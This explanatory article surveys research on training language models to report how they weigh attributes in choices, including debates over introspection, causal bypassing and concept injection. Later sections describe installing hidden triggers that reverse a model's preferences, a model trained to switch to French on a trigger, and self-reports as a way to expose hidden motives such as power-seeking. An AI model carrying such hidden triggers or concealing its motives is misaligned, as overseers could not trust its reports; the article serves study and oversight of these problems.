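# Dillon Plunkett on self-interpretability: training language models to explain their own decisions

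## What did Plunkett and his co-authors propose?

Self-interpretability is the ability of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to accurately describe the internal processes that produce its outputs. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Keerthi Reddy and colleagues proposed that researchers could ask a model why it made a choice, and could train it to answer more accurately. They see this as another way to understand these systems, alongside methods that study a model from the outside or examine its internal workings.

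Plunkett is a cognitive neuroscientist. According to the profile *Dillon Plunkett* at MATS, a fellowship programme where he is a mentor, he studied philosophy at Harvard and did his PhD there in Joshua Greene's laboratory. He was then a postdoc in the Subjectivity Lab and an Anthropic Fellow, and is now Chief Scientist of Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible wellbeing and moral status of AI systems. He conceived the 2025 project and ran the experiments while at Northeastern University. Adam Morris, a psychologist at Princeton, helped design the experiments and write the paper. Reddy helped design the final experiments, and Jorge Morales supervised the project.

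### Three ways to study a model

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developers never set by hand, so they cannot look up the reason for an output. Plunkett and his colleagues sort most attempts at this problem into two families. With black-box methods, researchers vary the input and record the output, much as cognitive scientists run behavioural experiments on people. For example, to find out whether ceiling height affects a model's condo recommendations, a researcher can offer it pairs of condos with different ceiling heights and count its choices. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what particular artificial neurons and circuits do, much as neuroscientists record from single cells in a brain. This work is difficult and still at an early stage.

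When people want to know why a friend turned down a flat, they ask the friend. Researchers can do the same with language models, because the models answer questions in words. Plunkett and colleagues call this third approach "just asking".

Plunkett and his co-authors suggest that self-reports, meaning a model's statements about its own states, tendencies or reasons, could supply hypotheses, which researchers would still have to test with existing methods. Suppose a model that screens rental listings reports that traffic noise counts heavily against a flat. A researcher can change the noise level in a listing, hold everything else fixed and see whether the model's choice changes. They can also look inside the network for a representation of noise, suppress it and see whether the choice changes then. If the choice changes in neither case, the report was probably false, but little time has been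 wasted. Without the report, the researcher would have to start from a long list of candidate factors.

The authors also suggest a more ambitious use for the training. If it makes self-reports more accurate in many domains where researchers can check them, they write, it may help in domains where no outside check is possible. This use is much more demanding, because the reports themselves would be the evidence. In their own work, the authors inferred from a model's choices what had driven them and compared that with what the model reported. They did not look inside the network, so combining self-reports with mechanistic interpretability is still a plan.

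*Introspective Interpretability*, from MIT CSAIL, proposes a similar programme of training models so that what they say about themselves has to match their internals and behaviour. It has the same motivation, which is to let people ask a model follow-up questions without building a special tool for each one.

Plunkett and colleagues study whether a model can correctly report a specific factor in its decision when a researcher asks about it, and how accurate that report is. A good deal of other research examines the chain of thought, the reasoning in plain language that many recent models write out before they answer, and checks whether it mentions the major factors that swayed the answer. Plunkett and colleagues also separate their question from research on confidence. A model may estimate correctly that its answer is wrong and still be unable to describe how it reached that answer.

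### How well people explain their own choices

Asking people to explain their decisions is reliable only up to a point, and psychologists disagree about how reliable it is. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson took a pessimistic view in their 1977 paper *Telling more than we can know*. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view as being that people are largely unaware of the factors behind most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences after the fact or confabulations. If that is right, a shopper can explain a purchase hardly any better than a bystander could.

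Plunkett and his co-authors, who include Morris from this human study, later used a similar method on models. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed on nine attributes (for homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic). Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had counted in their choices, known as its attribute weight. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices to recover the weights each person had actually used, and correlated these with the reported ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the reports did not track the choices at all.

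The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in a second and .57 for films. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was .44, far below the actual result, and only three guessed .80 or higher. About half of the participants in the home studies had chosen on a single attribute and only needed to name it, which made it easier to be accurate, but without them the averages were still .75 and .82. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, which is seldom the case outside a laboratory. Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the team measured could explain why.

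However, a person could report their weights accurately without introspection, by working them out from their past choices as a stranger might. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were lower by .17 for homes and .25 for films, so the participants seem to have drawn on something that their choices alone did not reveal. This kind of advantage over a well-informed outsider is called privileged access.

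Earlier research was more pessimistic, perhaps partly because studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of the participants here did so, while the rest took shortcuts, and a study that assumes the wrong method will misjudge how well people know their own. Plunkett and colleagues cite both sides of this dispute and take about .80 as the highest correlation yet observed in humans, although the second study of homes would raise that to .86. For their purposes, the human evidence supports the modest claim that a speaker can sometimes report attribute weights well, and that whether a given speaker does so has to be measured.

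### Earlier attempts with language models

Language models' self-reports give more reason for doubt. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) point out that whether a model outputs "I am in pain" can depend on how common such sentences are in its training text, or on whether human raters rewarded or discouraged them. In either case, the output would not be evidence about the model's internal state.

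Perez and Long's remedy was to train models to answer questions about themselves correctly. Developers would use many questions to which they already know the answers, such as whether the model can access the internet or how accurately it answers questions on some topic. They would keep whole categories of questions out of the training and test the model on those. If it did well, there would be some reason to hope that it would also answer reliably where nobody knows the answer. Perez and Long ultimately cared about questions of that kind, about whether a model is conscious or has pains or desires.

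They saw that a model might pass such tests without introspecting, by repeating what it had read about similar models or by generating a batch of answers and drawing conclusions from them. They therefore wanted to restrict both sources of information, and they proposed using a second model as a control. It would be trained on matching questions that call for no self-knowledge ("What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" in place of "What is *your* average accuracy?"). Researchers would then divide the first model's probability of saying it has desires, for instance, by the second model's. A ratio above 1 would be introspective evidence for desires, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence against them. Interpretability tools would help confirm that a relevant internal state had caused the report.

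Perez and Long ran no experiments, and wrote that they were not confident the reports could become reliable enough to be useful. Plunkett and colleagues describe their work as a step towards carrying out the proposal, though the goal has shifted from assessing models' moral status to explaining and controlling them.

Perez and Long also co-authored *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour without first producing it. A typical question asks whether the model's continuation of a number sequence would be odd or even. In the version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Binder and colleagues trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same kind of examples about the first. The reasoning resembles that of the human study with observers. If a model predicts itself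 better than another model with equivalent training data can, it probably has information that is not in the data.

The models did have this advantage. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The absolute scores were modest. On types of task it had not seen in training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, up from 32.6% before training. The models struggled to predict their behaviour when it was a long output such as a story, and the training did not carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects to the comparison itself, because two models with different training data or inductive biases may differ in ways that give one an edge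 without introspection.

Plunkett and colleagues accept that the experiment showed privileged self-knowledge, but object that it concerned only outputs. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a model could succeed by self-simulation, computing the answer internally (say, 8) and then computing that 8 is even. This process doesn't reveal why the answer was 8, and a researcher could also learn that the answer is even by running the prompt. For interpretability, the valuable reports are about what went into a decision, which nobody can read off from a single output.

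Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They used fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, to give models a broad tendency such as seeking or avoiding risk. The examples showed the behaviour without naming it. When the researchers later asked the models about themselves, with no hint of the tendency in the conversation, the models described it with significant accuracy. They could not have copied the description from the fine-tuning data, but the training that made them seek risk may also have taught them to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

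Plunkett and his colleagues wanted models to describe their preferences in more detail. "Risk-seeking" is a single coarse label, and explaining why a model preferred one loan to another requires knowing how much the interest rate mattered compared with, say, the length of the term. So they used Betley's method but asked for numbers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices between condos, loans, holidays and many other things, then asked the models to state how heavily they weighted each attribute. The choices followed randomly generated weights that never appeared in the training examples. Because the weights were random, a model was as likely to learn a preference for low ceilings as for high ones, so general knowledge of what people like would not help it answer. The models' answers were moderately accurate, and became more accurate after the models were trained to explain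 their decisions.

The design also avoids a difficulty that Perez and Long had foreseen. Training a model on questions about its internal processes requires the correct answers, and they expected that many of these would not be available until interpretability tools improved. Plunkett and colleagues chose the answers in advance and trained the model to behave accordingly. They could then use its later choices to check how well it had learned the weights.

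The paper exists in two versions. The title of the first, from May 2025, ended with "and Improve with Training", and in the abstract Plunkett and his co-authors wrote of developing models' capacity to "introspect and explain" their own functioning. In the November 2025 revision, they dropped the end of the title and shortened the phrase in the abstract to "explain". The change to the abstract matters more. Introspection in the strict sense means reporting an internal state because that state is present, and a model can produce an accurate report in other ways. The authors had already written in footnotes to the first version that they were agnostic about whether the models introspected. They therefore use "introspection training" only as a label for fine-tuning a model on examples of accurate self-reports, whatever mechanism produces the improvement.

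## What did the experiments find?

Plunkett and his colleagues began by training the models to follow preferences that the researchers had chosen.

### Giving a model known preferences

The researchers gave each of 100 fictional characters one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos, and Jason Bourne chooses between central vacuum systems. Each kind of choice has five numerical attributes, which for the vacuum systems are suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency. The characters help keep the 100 kinds of choice distinct. They also mean that the model only has to say what someone like Macbeth would want, which avoids the problem that training leads many chatbots to deny having preferences of their own.

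For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between -100 and +100. These are the target weights, the preferences they wanted the model to acquire. A positive weight means that more of the attribute counts in an option's favour, and a negative weight means that more of it counts against. Square feet and decibels have no common unit, so the choice rule first converts every value to a scale from 0, the bottom of the attribute's range, to 1, the top. It then multiplies each converted value *x* by its weight *w* and adds up the results:

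score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The agent picks the option with the higher score. Here is an invented case for Macbeth and two condos:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A: value | Condo A: points | Condo B: value | Condo B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +80 | .9 | +72 | .5 | +40 |
| Natural light | +35 | .4 | +14 | .6 | +21 |
| Ceiling height | -60 | .8 | -48 | .2 | -12 |
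| Quiet | +10 | .5 | +5 | .7 | +7 |
| Walkability | -20 | .3 | -6 | .6 | -12 |
| Score | | | 37 | | 44 |

Macbeth takes condo B. An accurate report of how he chooses would give the five weights: floor area 80, natural light 35, ceiling height -60, quiet 10 and walkability -20.

Such a report describes a general policy, not the reason for this particular choice. Floor area has the largest weight, but it favours condo A. Condo B wins mainly because of its low ceilings, which put it 36 points ahead on that attribute. Plunkett and colleagues asked only for the weights, but *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) deals with single choices. It also estimates weights from a model's choices, then identifies the attribute that most strongly supports the option those weights predict, which in Macbeth's case would be ceiling height.

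Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each of 100 agents. Each example showed two options and the correct answer, "A" or "B". For an agent such as Macbeth, the condos he picked were the model's only evidence that he dislikes high ceilings.

To check what the models had learned, the researchers then gave them new pairs of options and analysed their choices with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each difference between two options shifts the odds of choosing one over the other. These estimates are the learned weights. If a model tends to reject the condo with higher ceilings when the other differences are taken into account, its learned weight for ceiling height is negative.

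The learned weights correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had acquired the preferences well but not perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues think the discrepancies plausibly come from common sense, such as the belief that most people would like a larger condo. Because of these discrepancies, they judged the models' reports against the learned weights. If the target weight for floor area was +10 but the model now chooses as if it were +30, the accurate report is +30.

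To get a report, the researchers opened a separate conversation, named the character and showed a pair of options. They told the model to state how heavily it believed it had weighted each attribute while making its decision, on a scale from -100 to 100, and to answer with only five numbers. The model had not made any decision in that conversation.

### How accurate were the reports?

The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship between the two sets of weights accounts for about 29% of the variation for GPT-4o and 25% for GPT-4o-mini. As a rough guide, if both sets followed bell curves, reports with a correlation of .54 would put two randomly chosen attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reports contained information about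 the learned weights, but anyone who relied on a single report would often be misled.

A model might have reached this level without any knowledge of itself, but the design rules out two ways of doing so. One is guessing from common sense, which helps little when the weights are random. The researchers also tested this by asking the original models, before fine-tuning, to report weights for the same choices. The original models' answers correlated at only .10 and -.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models had learned. This comparison also accounts for the common sense that remained in the learned weights, since the original models could have guessed that part too.

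A model could also work out the weights from its own choices, as the paid observers did in the human study by Morris and colleagues, but the separate conversations prevent this.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who are otherwise sceptical about claims of introspection, describe this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* as the most carefully controlled positive result in research on models' self-reports. They add that an outsider can also estimate the weights by giving the model enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them. The model's advantage is therefore over an observer who sees only one conversation. The controls also do not show how the model arrives at its answer, and it may be repeating a stored fact about its preferences. The figures seem not to have changed when the paper was revised, since Singh and colleagues cite it under its revised title and give the same correlations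 as the first version.

### Training the models to report

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models introspection training, using examples of accurate reports for 50 of the 100 agents, and then asked for reports about agents left out of the training. The correlation rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini, close to the .80 that the researchers take as the best result in humans. A correlation of .74 accounts for about 55% of the variation, and under the same bell-curve assumption the model would order two attributes correctly about 77% of the time.

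The weights of the remaining agents were random too, so the models could not have learned Bourne's weights for vacuum systems from correct reports about Macbeth's weights for condos. They must have already learned Bourne's weights from the example choices, and the new training helped them report those weights.

Training could have helped simply by showing the model how to use the reporting scale. The researchers' instructions gave a scale from -100 to 100 but did not explain what a negative number meant. A model that had learned to avoid noisy vacuum systems might have reported 70 for noise, meaning that noise mattered a great deal, when the right answer was -70. Examples of correct reports would clear this up. They could also teach the model to use the scale in the same way for every agent. The correlation would fall if the model exaggerated for Macbeth and understated for Bourne, but not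 if every report were too small by the same factor.

A correction of this kind would be useful to readers of the reports, although it would not give the model any more information about its decisions. The results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. A simple test would be to explain in the instructions what the negative numbers mean and measure how much more accurate the model's reports become without training.

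### Does the training generalise?

The first two experiments concerned preferences that the researchers had trained into the models. To be useful in practice, self-interpretability must also let a model describe its native preferences, which nobody chose for it. Plunkett and colleagues therefore created 100 new agents with new kinds of choice, none of which had appeared in any fine-tuning. For example, a model deciding which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer could rely only on its own beliefs about him.

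The researchers had each model make 100 choices for each new agent and estimated the weights by logistic regression, as before. They asked for reports before and after introspection training, which this time covered all 100 original agents. GPT-4o's correlation rose from .46 to .71, and GPT-4o-mini's from .40 to .70. The researchers estimated the overall effect of the training on the two models with a 95% highest-density interval of .21 to .35, the range of most probable values given the data and their statistical model.

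In their later summary of the work, Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the models acquired a more general ability or tendency to report accurately how they make trade-offs, rather than just learning to report what fine-tuning had put into them.

The improvement is clear, but its cause is harder to establish than in the earlier experiments because native preferences are not random. A model presumably chooses cereal for Valjean based on what a poor man in nineteenth-century France would want, and anyone who knows *Les Misérables* could guess similar weights. The model could report its weights fairly accurately by making the same guess, even if it had no information about its own decisions.

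*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Before any fine-tuning on preferences, all but the smallest reported their weights more accurately than chance, and the larger models did better. This is some evidence for the paper's hypothesis that the models use the same common sense to make the choices and to report on them. If the hypothesis is right, the starting correlations of .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini may involve little or no self-knowledge.

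Common sense does not so easily explain the rise to about .70. The example reports used in training contained random weights, so they taught the models nothing about what people like. If anything, they discouraged guessing, since a model that answered from common sense would have got most of the examples wrong. The training may still have led the models to consult their beliefs about a character more carefully, which could have been enough to bring their reports closer to choices based on the same beliefs.

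The more serious alternative explanation is that training taught the models to use the scale better. Random weights can teach a model what a negative number means as well as sensible ones can. In ordinary shopping, people want less of many attributes, such as price, noise or sugar, so a model that did not account for the minus sign would make many errors about its native preferences. Correcting those errors could raise the correlation considerably. This explanation is an inference from the design, and Plunkett and colleagues do not report testing it for native preferences.

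Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving a different model the same introspection training and asking it to state the weights that GPT-4o uses for Valjean's cereals. If it did as well as GPT-4o, common sense and a good grasp of the scale would be enough to explain the result. Binder and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. For the native preferences, Plunkett and colleagues compared each model only with itself before the training. Researchers could also look separately at the attributes on which a model's choices depart from what most people would want. An overseer would learn something new from a report on those attributes, and an average over all the attributes may hide how well the model does on them.

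At best, the training carried over only to other choices of the same form, with two options and five numerical attributes. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test entirely different internal processes. Singh and colleagues raise the related worry that, in research that depends on fine-tuning, the training may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity.

### Other versions of the experiment

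Plunkett and colleagues later ran similar experiments without the characters, instructing the model how to make its own choices. They say the results were similar, but give no figures. The later experiments matter because a model that reports Macbeth's weights may seem to be describing a character and not itself.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the first experiment on newer models. Plunkett is one of the three authors, so the replication was not independent. They trained Qwen3 models on the choices of 100 characters, using models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between learned and target weights. Accurate reports were much rarer. As training replaced the models' common-sense preferences with random ones, the reports became less accurate, and accuracy began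 to recover only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. The researchers have no explanation for this.

In a further run with adjusted training settings, the largest model's reports improved long after its choices had. Early in training, its learned weights correlated at .82 with the target weights, but its reported weights correlated at only .25 with the learned ones. Later in training, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83. The model had seen no examples of self-reports, so more practice at choosing was enough to make its reports accurate. Its final accuracy was about the same when the researchers let it reason in writing before answering.

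The .83 correlation is higher than any GPT-4o achieved, even after introspection training, but the figures are not strictly comparable. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character, which smooths out random variation, and calculated a separate correlation for each character. They had also tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one that scored best on choices and reports together, so the result shows what a model of this size can do under good conditions rather than what it usually does. Google's Gemma 4 gave similar results. Only the larger of the two sizes tested, with 31 billion parameters, produced strongly accurate reports, and it did so without the long delay.

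These results suggest that models other than OpenAI's can also give accurate reports, and that accuracy depends heavily on a model's size and how long it trains. Atkinson and colleagues trained their models only on choices, so the results are not direct evidence about introspection training or its effect on native preferences.

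## Do the models look inward, or repeat something they learned?

Plunkett and his colleagues did not test whether the models introspect. In their later summary, they describe two mechanisms that would fit the results.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to avoid high ceilings on Macbeth's behalf, and the model correctly reports a weight of -60. If the model is introspecting, some part of the network registers the effect of ceiling height as the model compares two condos, and the report draws on that. Alternatively, the same fine-tuning may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model repeats when someone asks. The authors call this cached self-knowledge. The causal chains look like this:

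- Introspection: fine-tuning → decision process → report
- Cached self-knowledge: fine-tuning → decision process, and separately fine-tuning → stored fact → report

If researchers could remove the aversion to high ceilings without changing the rest of the network, an introspecting model would stop reporting -60, but a model repeating a cached fact would still report it.

The experiments cannot distinguish introspection from recall, because a model that had stored its weights as a fact could report them even though they were random and the conversation was new. Introspection training does not settle the question, since it could teach a model either to observe its decisions or to look up what it has stored. The fresh conversation makes introspection slightly less plausible, because the model reported its weights there without having chosen a condo. To introspect, it would have had to work out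 the choice internally while reading the two options.

The authors think either mechanism could be useful, but Morris and Plunkett expect cached knowledge to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot store a fact about every situation a model will encounter. For example, a model that screens loan applications might have stored the fact that it bases its decisions mostly on income. On an unusual application, it might start to rely on the applicant's postcode but would still report income. A report that depends on the decision process could in principle reflect the change.

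### Causal bypassing

Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. In November 2025, Morris and Plunkett described a problem with this method called causal bypassing, in which the intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state. Betley and colleagues had already raised this possibility about their own risk-seeking models. Morris and Plunkett argued that the problem affects nearly every test of introspection in language models, including their own.

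Fine-tuning can change a model's preference and store a description of it at the same time. Similarly, researchers sometimes slip a hint into a question and check whether the model reports using it. The hint may sway the answer and also lead the model to mention it simply because it is in the text. The model might therefore have mentioned the hint even if the hint had not affected its answer.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, showed that training on accurate self-reports can produce this fault. They fine-tuned small models to report internal states that could be set precisely, such as the activation of a single artificial neuron (how strongly it responds to a piece of text). The reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running and asked again. For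 neurons in the later layers (the stages in which a model processes text), the reports mostly did not track the new value, because the models had learned to estimate the activation from other clues. Reports on neurons in early layers did better when the word in question came just before the request for a report, with correlations as high as .86.

Tang and colleagues then also overwrote values during training, and trained the models to report the new value. This removed most of the bypassing. It also made reports of the neurons' natural values more accurate, especially on text unlike the training examples, such as Bengali text for a model trained on English. This partly supports Morris and Plunkett's view that reports which depend on the state are more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. However, the models could not report on neurons or layers left out of the training.

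The result bears directly on introspection training, which also rewards accurate reports however the model arrives at them. Tang and colleagues list Plunkett and his co-authors' work among studies in which nobody can rule out bypassing without a clear account of the mechanism. Their remedy would be hard to apply to Macbeth's condos, because researchers would have to find the weight for ceiling height in the network and alter it while the model is running.

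### The dispute over concept injection

Morris and Plunkett thought one experiment had avoided the problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models by concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average pattern for other words to get a pattern for bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations as it ran and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

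With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the method in open models. The Claude models almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Morris and Plunkett gave little weight to the model naming the concept, because a model with a bread pattern added to it may simply talk about bread. The "yes" seemed more informative to them because nothing about bread suggests injected thoughts, and they could see no way for the pattern to produce a "yes" unless the model had detected the change.

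A commenter called Derek, apparently Derek Shiller, suggested that the injection might make the model more likely to mention bread, and that in a conversation about injected thoughts the natural way to do so is to say "yes" first. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay that seems to be by the same writer, compares this to pinching people while asking whether they feel pain and counting "ouch" as a yes. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and amended their post to say that even this part of the experiment might not avoid causal bypassing.

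Lindsey then told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed no injected thought, so a model that was merely disposed to mention bread could say "no" and still mention it. The results were similar, which counts against Shiller's explanation, though Shiller still thought a subtler indirect route was possible. The same exchange produced an idea for a harder test, in which researchers would tell the model that some trials inject thoughts about trains, for example, and then inject a thought about bread instead. A model that was merely disposed to mention bread should then be more likely to say "no".

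Others have asked what the models detect. Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey compared injected trials only with normal ones, so a model could succeed by noticing something odd. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no injection. Four open models often reported an injection there too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect that something has happened to them without reliably identifying what.

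Such an alarm would still respond to the model's internal state, so it would not count as bypassing. But it would help little with attribute weights, where a report is useful only for its content.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of injection studies and repeated their experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are models that outsiders cannot examine, so Shiller puts the burden on the companies to show that those models are different. Plunkett's organisation, Eleos, published the review.

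### A trigger that reverses the preferences

Morris and Plunkett have proposed their own test for attribute weights in a grant application on Manifund, a funding website, with Morris as lead investigator. They would train a model to reverse its preferences whenever a hidden trigger appears. For example, a model that normally prefers large condos would prefer small ones. They would then ask the model for its weights with the trigger present.

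If the normal weight for floor area is +80, a model that observes its own decision should now report something near -80, while one that repeats a cached fact should still report +80. Morris and Plunkett write that a correct report of the altered preferences would be "compelling evidence for real-time introspection".

Neither outcome would settle the matter alone, because researchers would have to install the trigger by fine-tuning, which could also store a second fact, that small condos are better when the trigger is present. This worry is realistic. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that learned to switch to French in response to a trigger. Its self-reports hardly ever revealed the behaviour before the model had acquired it, but did so more than half the time afterwards. The model had been seeing the training examples all along, so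 the timing suggests that such reports do not merely repeat them, but it does not rule out that a description forms together with the behaviour.

The test would be more convincing if the trigger also reversed choices that were not part of the trigger training. If a model had learned the trigger only on condos and holidays, and then reversed both its choices of vacuum cleaner and its reports about them, it could not be repeating a stored fact about how it chooses vacuum cleaners under the trigger. It might still have learned a crude rule to flip its answers, so researchers would also need to check that the trigger did not change unrelated numbers.

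A report of +80 would suggest a cached fact, but only if the trigger had taken effect. The model might reverse its preferences when it picks "A" or "B" but not when it lists weights, and then it would have no reversed decision to observe.

The application mentions "one small working prototype" of the test. As of December 2026, no results seem to have been published.

### Evidence from inside the network

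The closest published evidence comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who examined the internals of the models in their replication. They define introspection as self-report that is both accurate and caused by the process it describes. To study the cause, they compared two versions of their largest Qwen3 model from before and after its reports became accurate.

The researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning layer by layer to see where each version kept its preferences. In the later version, the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if they are available early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use. A further experiment supports this: a 14-billion-parameter model that reported badly after ordinary training did much better when they fine-tuned only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40, while fine-tuning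 only later layers did not help.

They then tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the network. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character and chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to each task. The average similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, was .34 for accurate reporters and .08 for inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the others choosing relied most on layer 49. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

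If an accurate model stored its self-description largely separately from the machinery that makes its choices, the two should overlap little. The finding is therefore evidence against the simplest version of cached self-knowledge, at least for the average accurate model. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model, because the two groups' scores overlapped and, across 100 characters within a single model, similarity and accuracy correlated at only .20. The researchers acknowledge that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

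Few people have published criticism aimed directly at Plunkett and his colleagues' study. The fullest takes up part of *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, which finds "little evidence for robust forms of introspection" in that study or in similar ones. There is also a third possibility that would produce the same overlap. A model could use a single description of Macbeth both to choose his condos and to report his weights. Similarly, a model that writes dialogue for Spider-Man can have him praise justice in one scene and refuse a villain's offer in another. It does not need to examine Spider-Man's thoughts, or its own, because one description of the character supplies both lines.

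This explanation fits the original experiments especially well because the models were choosing for characters. It could also cover the later versions without characters, since a model may hold a description of the AI assistant it plays. According to the essay, though, exact trade-offs are harder to store in a description than a label such as "risk-seeking", which makes the attribute-weight results more interesting than most.

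Whether a shared description counts as introspection depends on the definition. Atkinson and colleagues look for reports that are causally tied to whatever drives the choices. A shared description would meet that test, because changing the description would change both the choices and the reports. The essay's definition also requires the model to represent its own mental states as such, which a description of Macbeth does not do.

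### Stricter definitions

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a self-report, whatever mechanism produces it, counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgment an outsider could make with the same amount of computation or less. The paper applies this standard to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word from a model's predictions. Models could sometimes judge their own temperature, but they judged other models' just as well, so they seemed to have no special access to their own.

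Song and colleagues' standard is hard to meet for attribute weights. An outsider could estimate the weights by showing the model a few pairs of condos and averaging, for each attribute, how far the chosen condo exceeds the rejected one on the scale from 0 to 1. A rough calculation, which assumes random weights and a model that always follows them, suggests that these estimates would correlate with the weights at about .54 after three choices and .74 after nine. These figures match GPT-4o's scores before and after introspection training. Real choices are less consistent, so the outsider would need somewhat more of them, but the model outputs only one letter for each choice, compared with five numbers for a report. Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 choices per character to estimate the weights, although they could also see how confident the model was in each choice.

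By this standard, the reports have little or no advantage when an outsider can easily test the model's choices. They could still have an advantage when the relevant behaviour is too rare to observe or too risky to provoke.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, and the model must have a representation that is about those states. They show that one line of research, in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, fails the first condition, because simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well. They did not re-run the attribute-weight experiments, where the prompts contain no clue to the random weights.

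The second condition is much harder to meet. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. Its report would be reliable and caused by the internal state, but Singh and colleagues would not call that self-monitoring. A model might likewise have a direct pathway that turns the negative weight it gives high ceilings into the number -60. It could then pass the hidden-trigger test and still fail their second condition. That would matter to people who treat introspection as a sign of a mind, but much less to people who only want to know why the model rejected a condo.

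## Could trained self-reports help people oversee and debug AI systems?

Plunkett and his colleagues think trained self-reports could help. They propose that developers first train a model to report accurately on things they can measure, such as how heavily it weighs floor area in its decisions, and then show that the accuracy carries over to kinds of questions outside the training. If it carries over widely enough, they argue, developers can rely on the model's reports about things that nobody can measure.

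Plunkett and colleagues suggest that a model trained to report on its own decisions might reveal a dangerous motive, such as a drive to gain power. More routinely, AI systems produce outputs based on biased reasoning or invented information. If a model could name the factors behind an answer, it would help engineers find the fault and users decide whether to trust the answer. For example, a doctor might accept a model's advice to discharge a patient if it was based on blood tests, but not if it was based mostly on the patient's age.

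The argument depends mainly on the second step. The experiments on attribute weights support the first, and the third can be no more reliable than the second. The best evidence for the second step so far is the improvement in reports about native preferences, but those preferences still concerned options described in numbers. A drive to gain power might have no numerical scale, and might appear only in rare situations or during a long plan.

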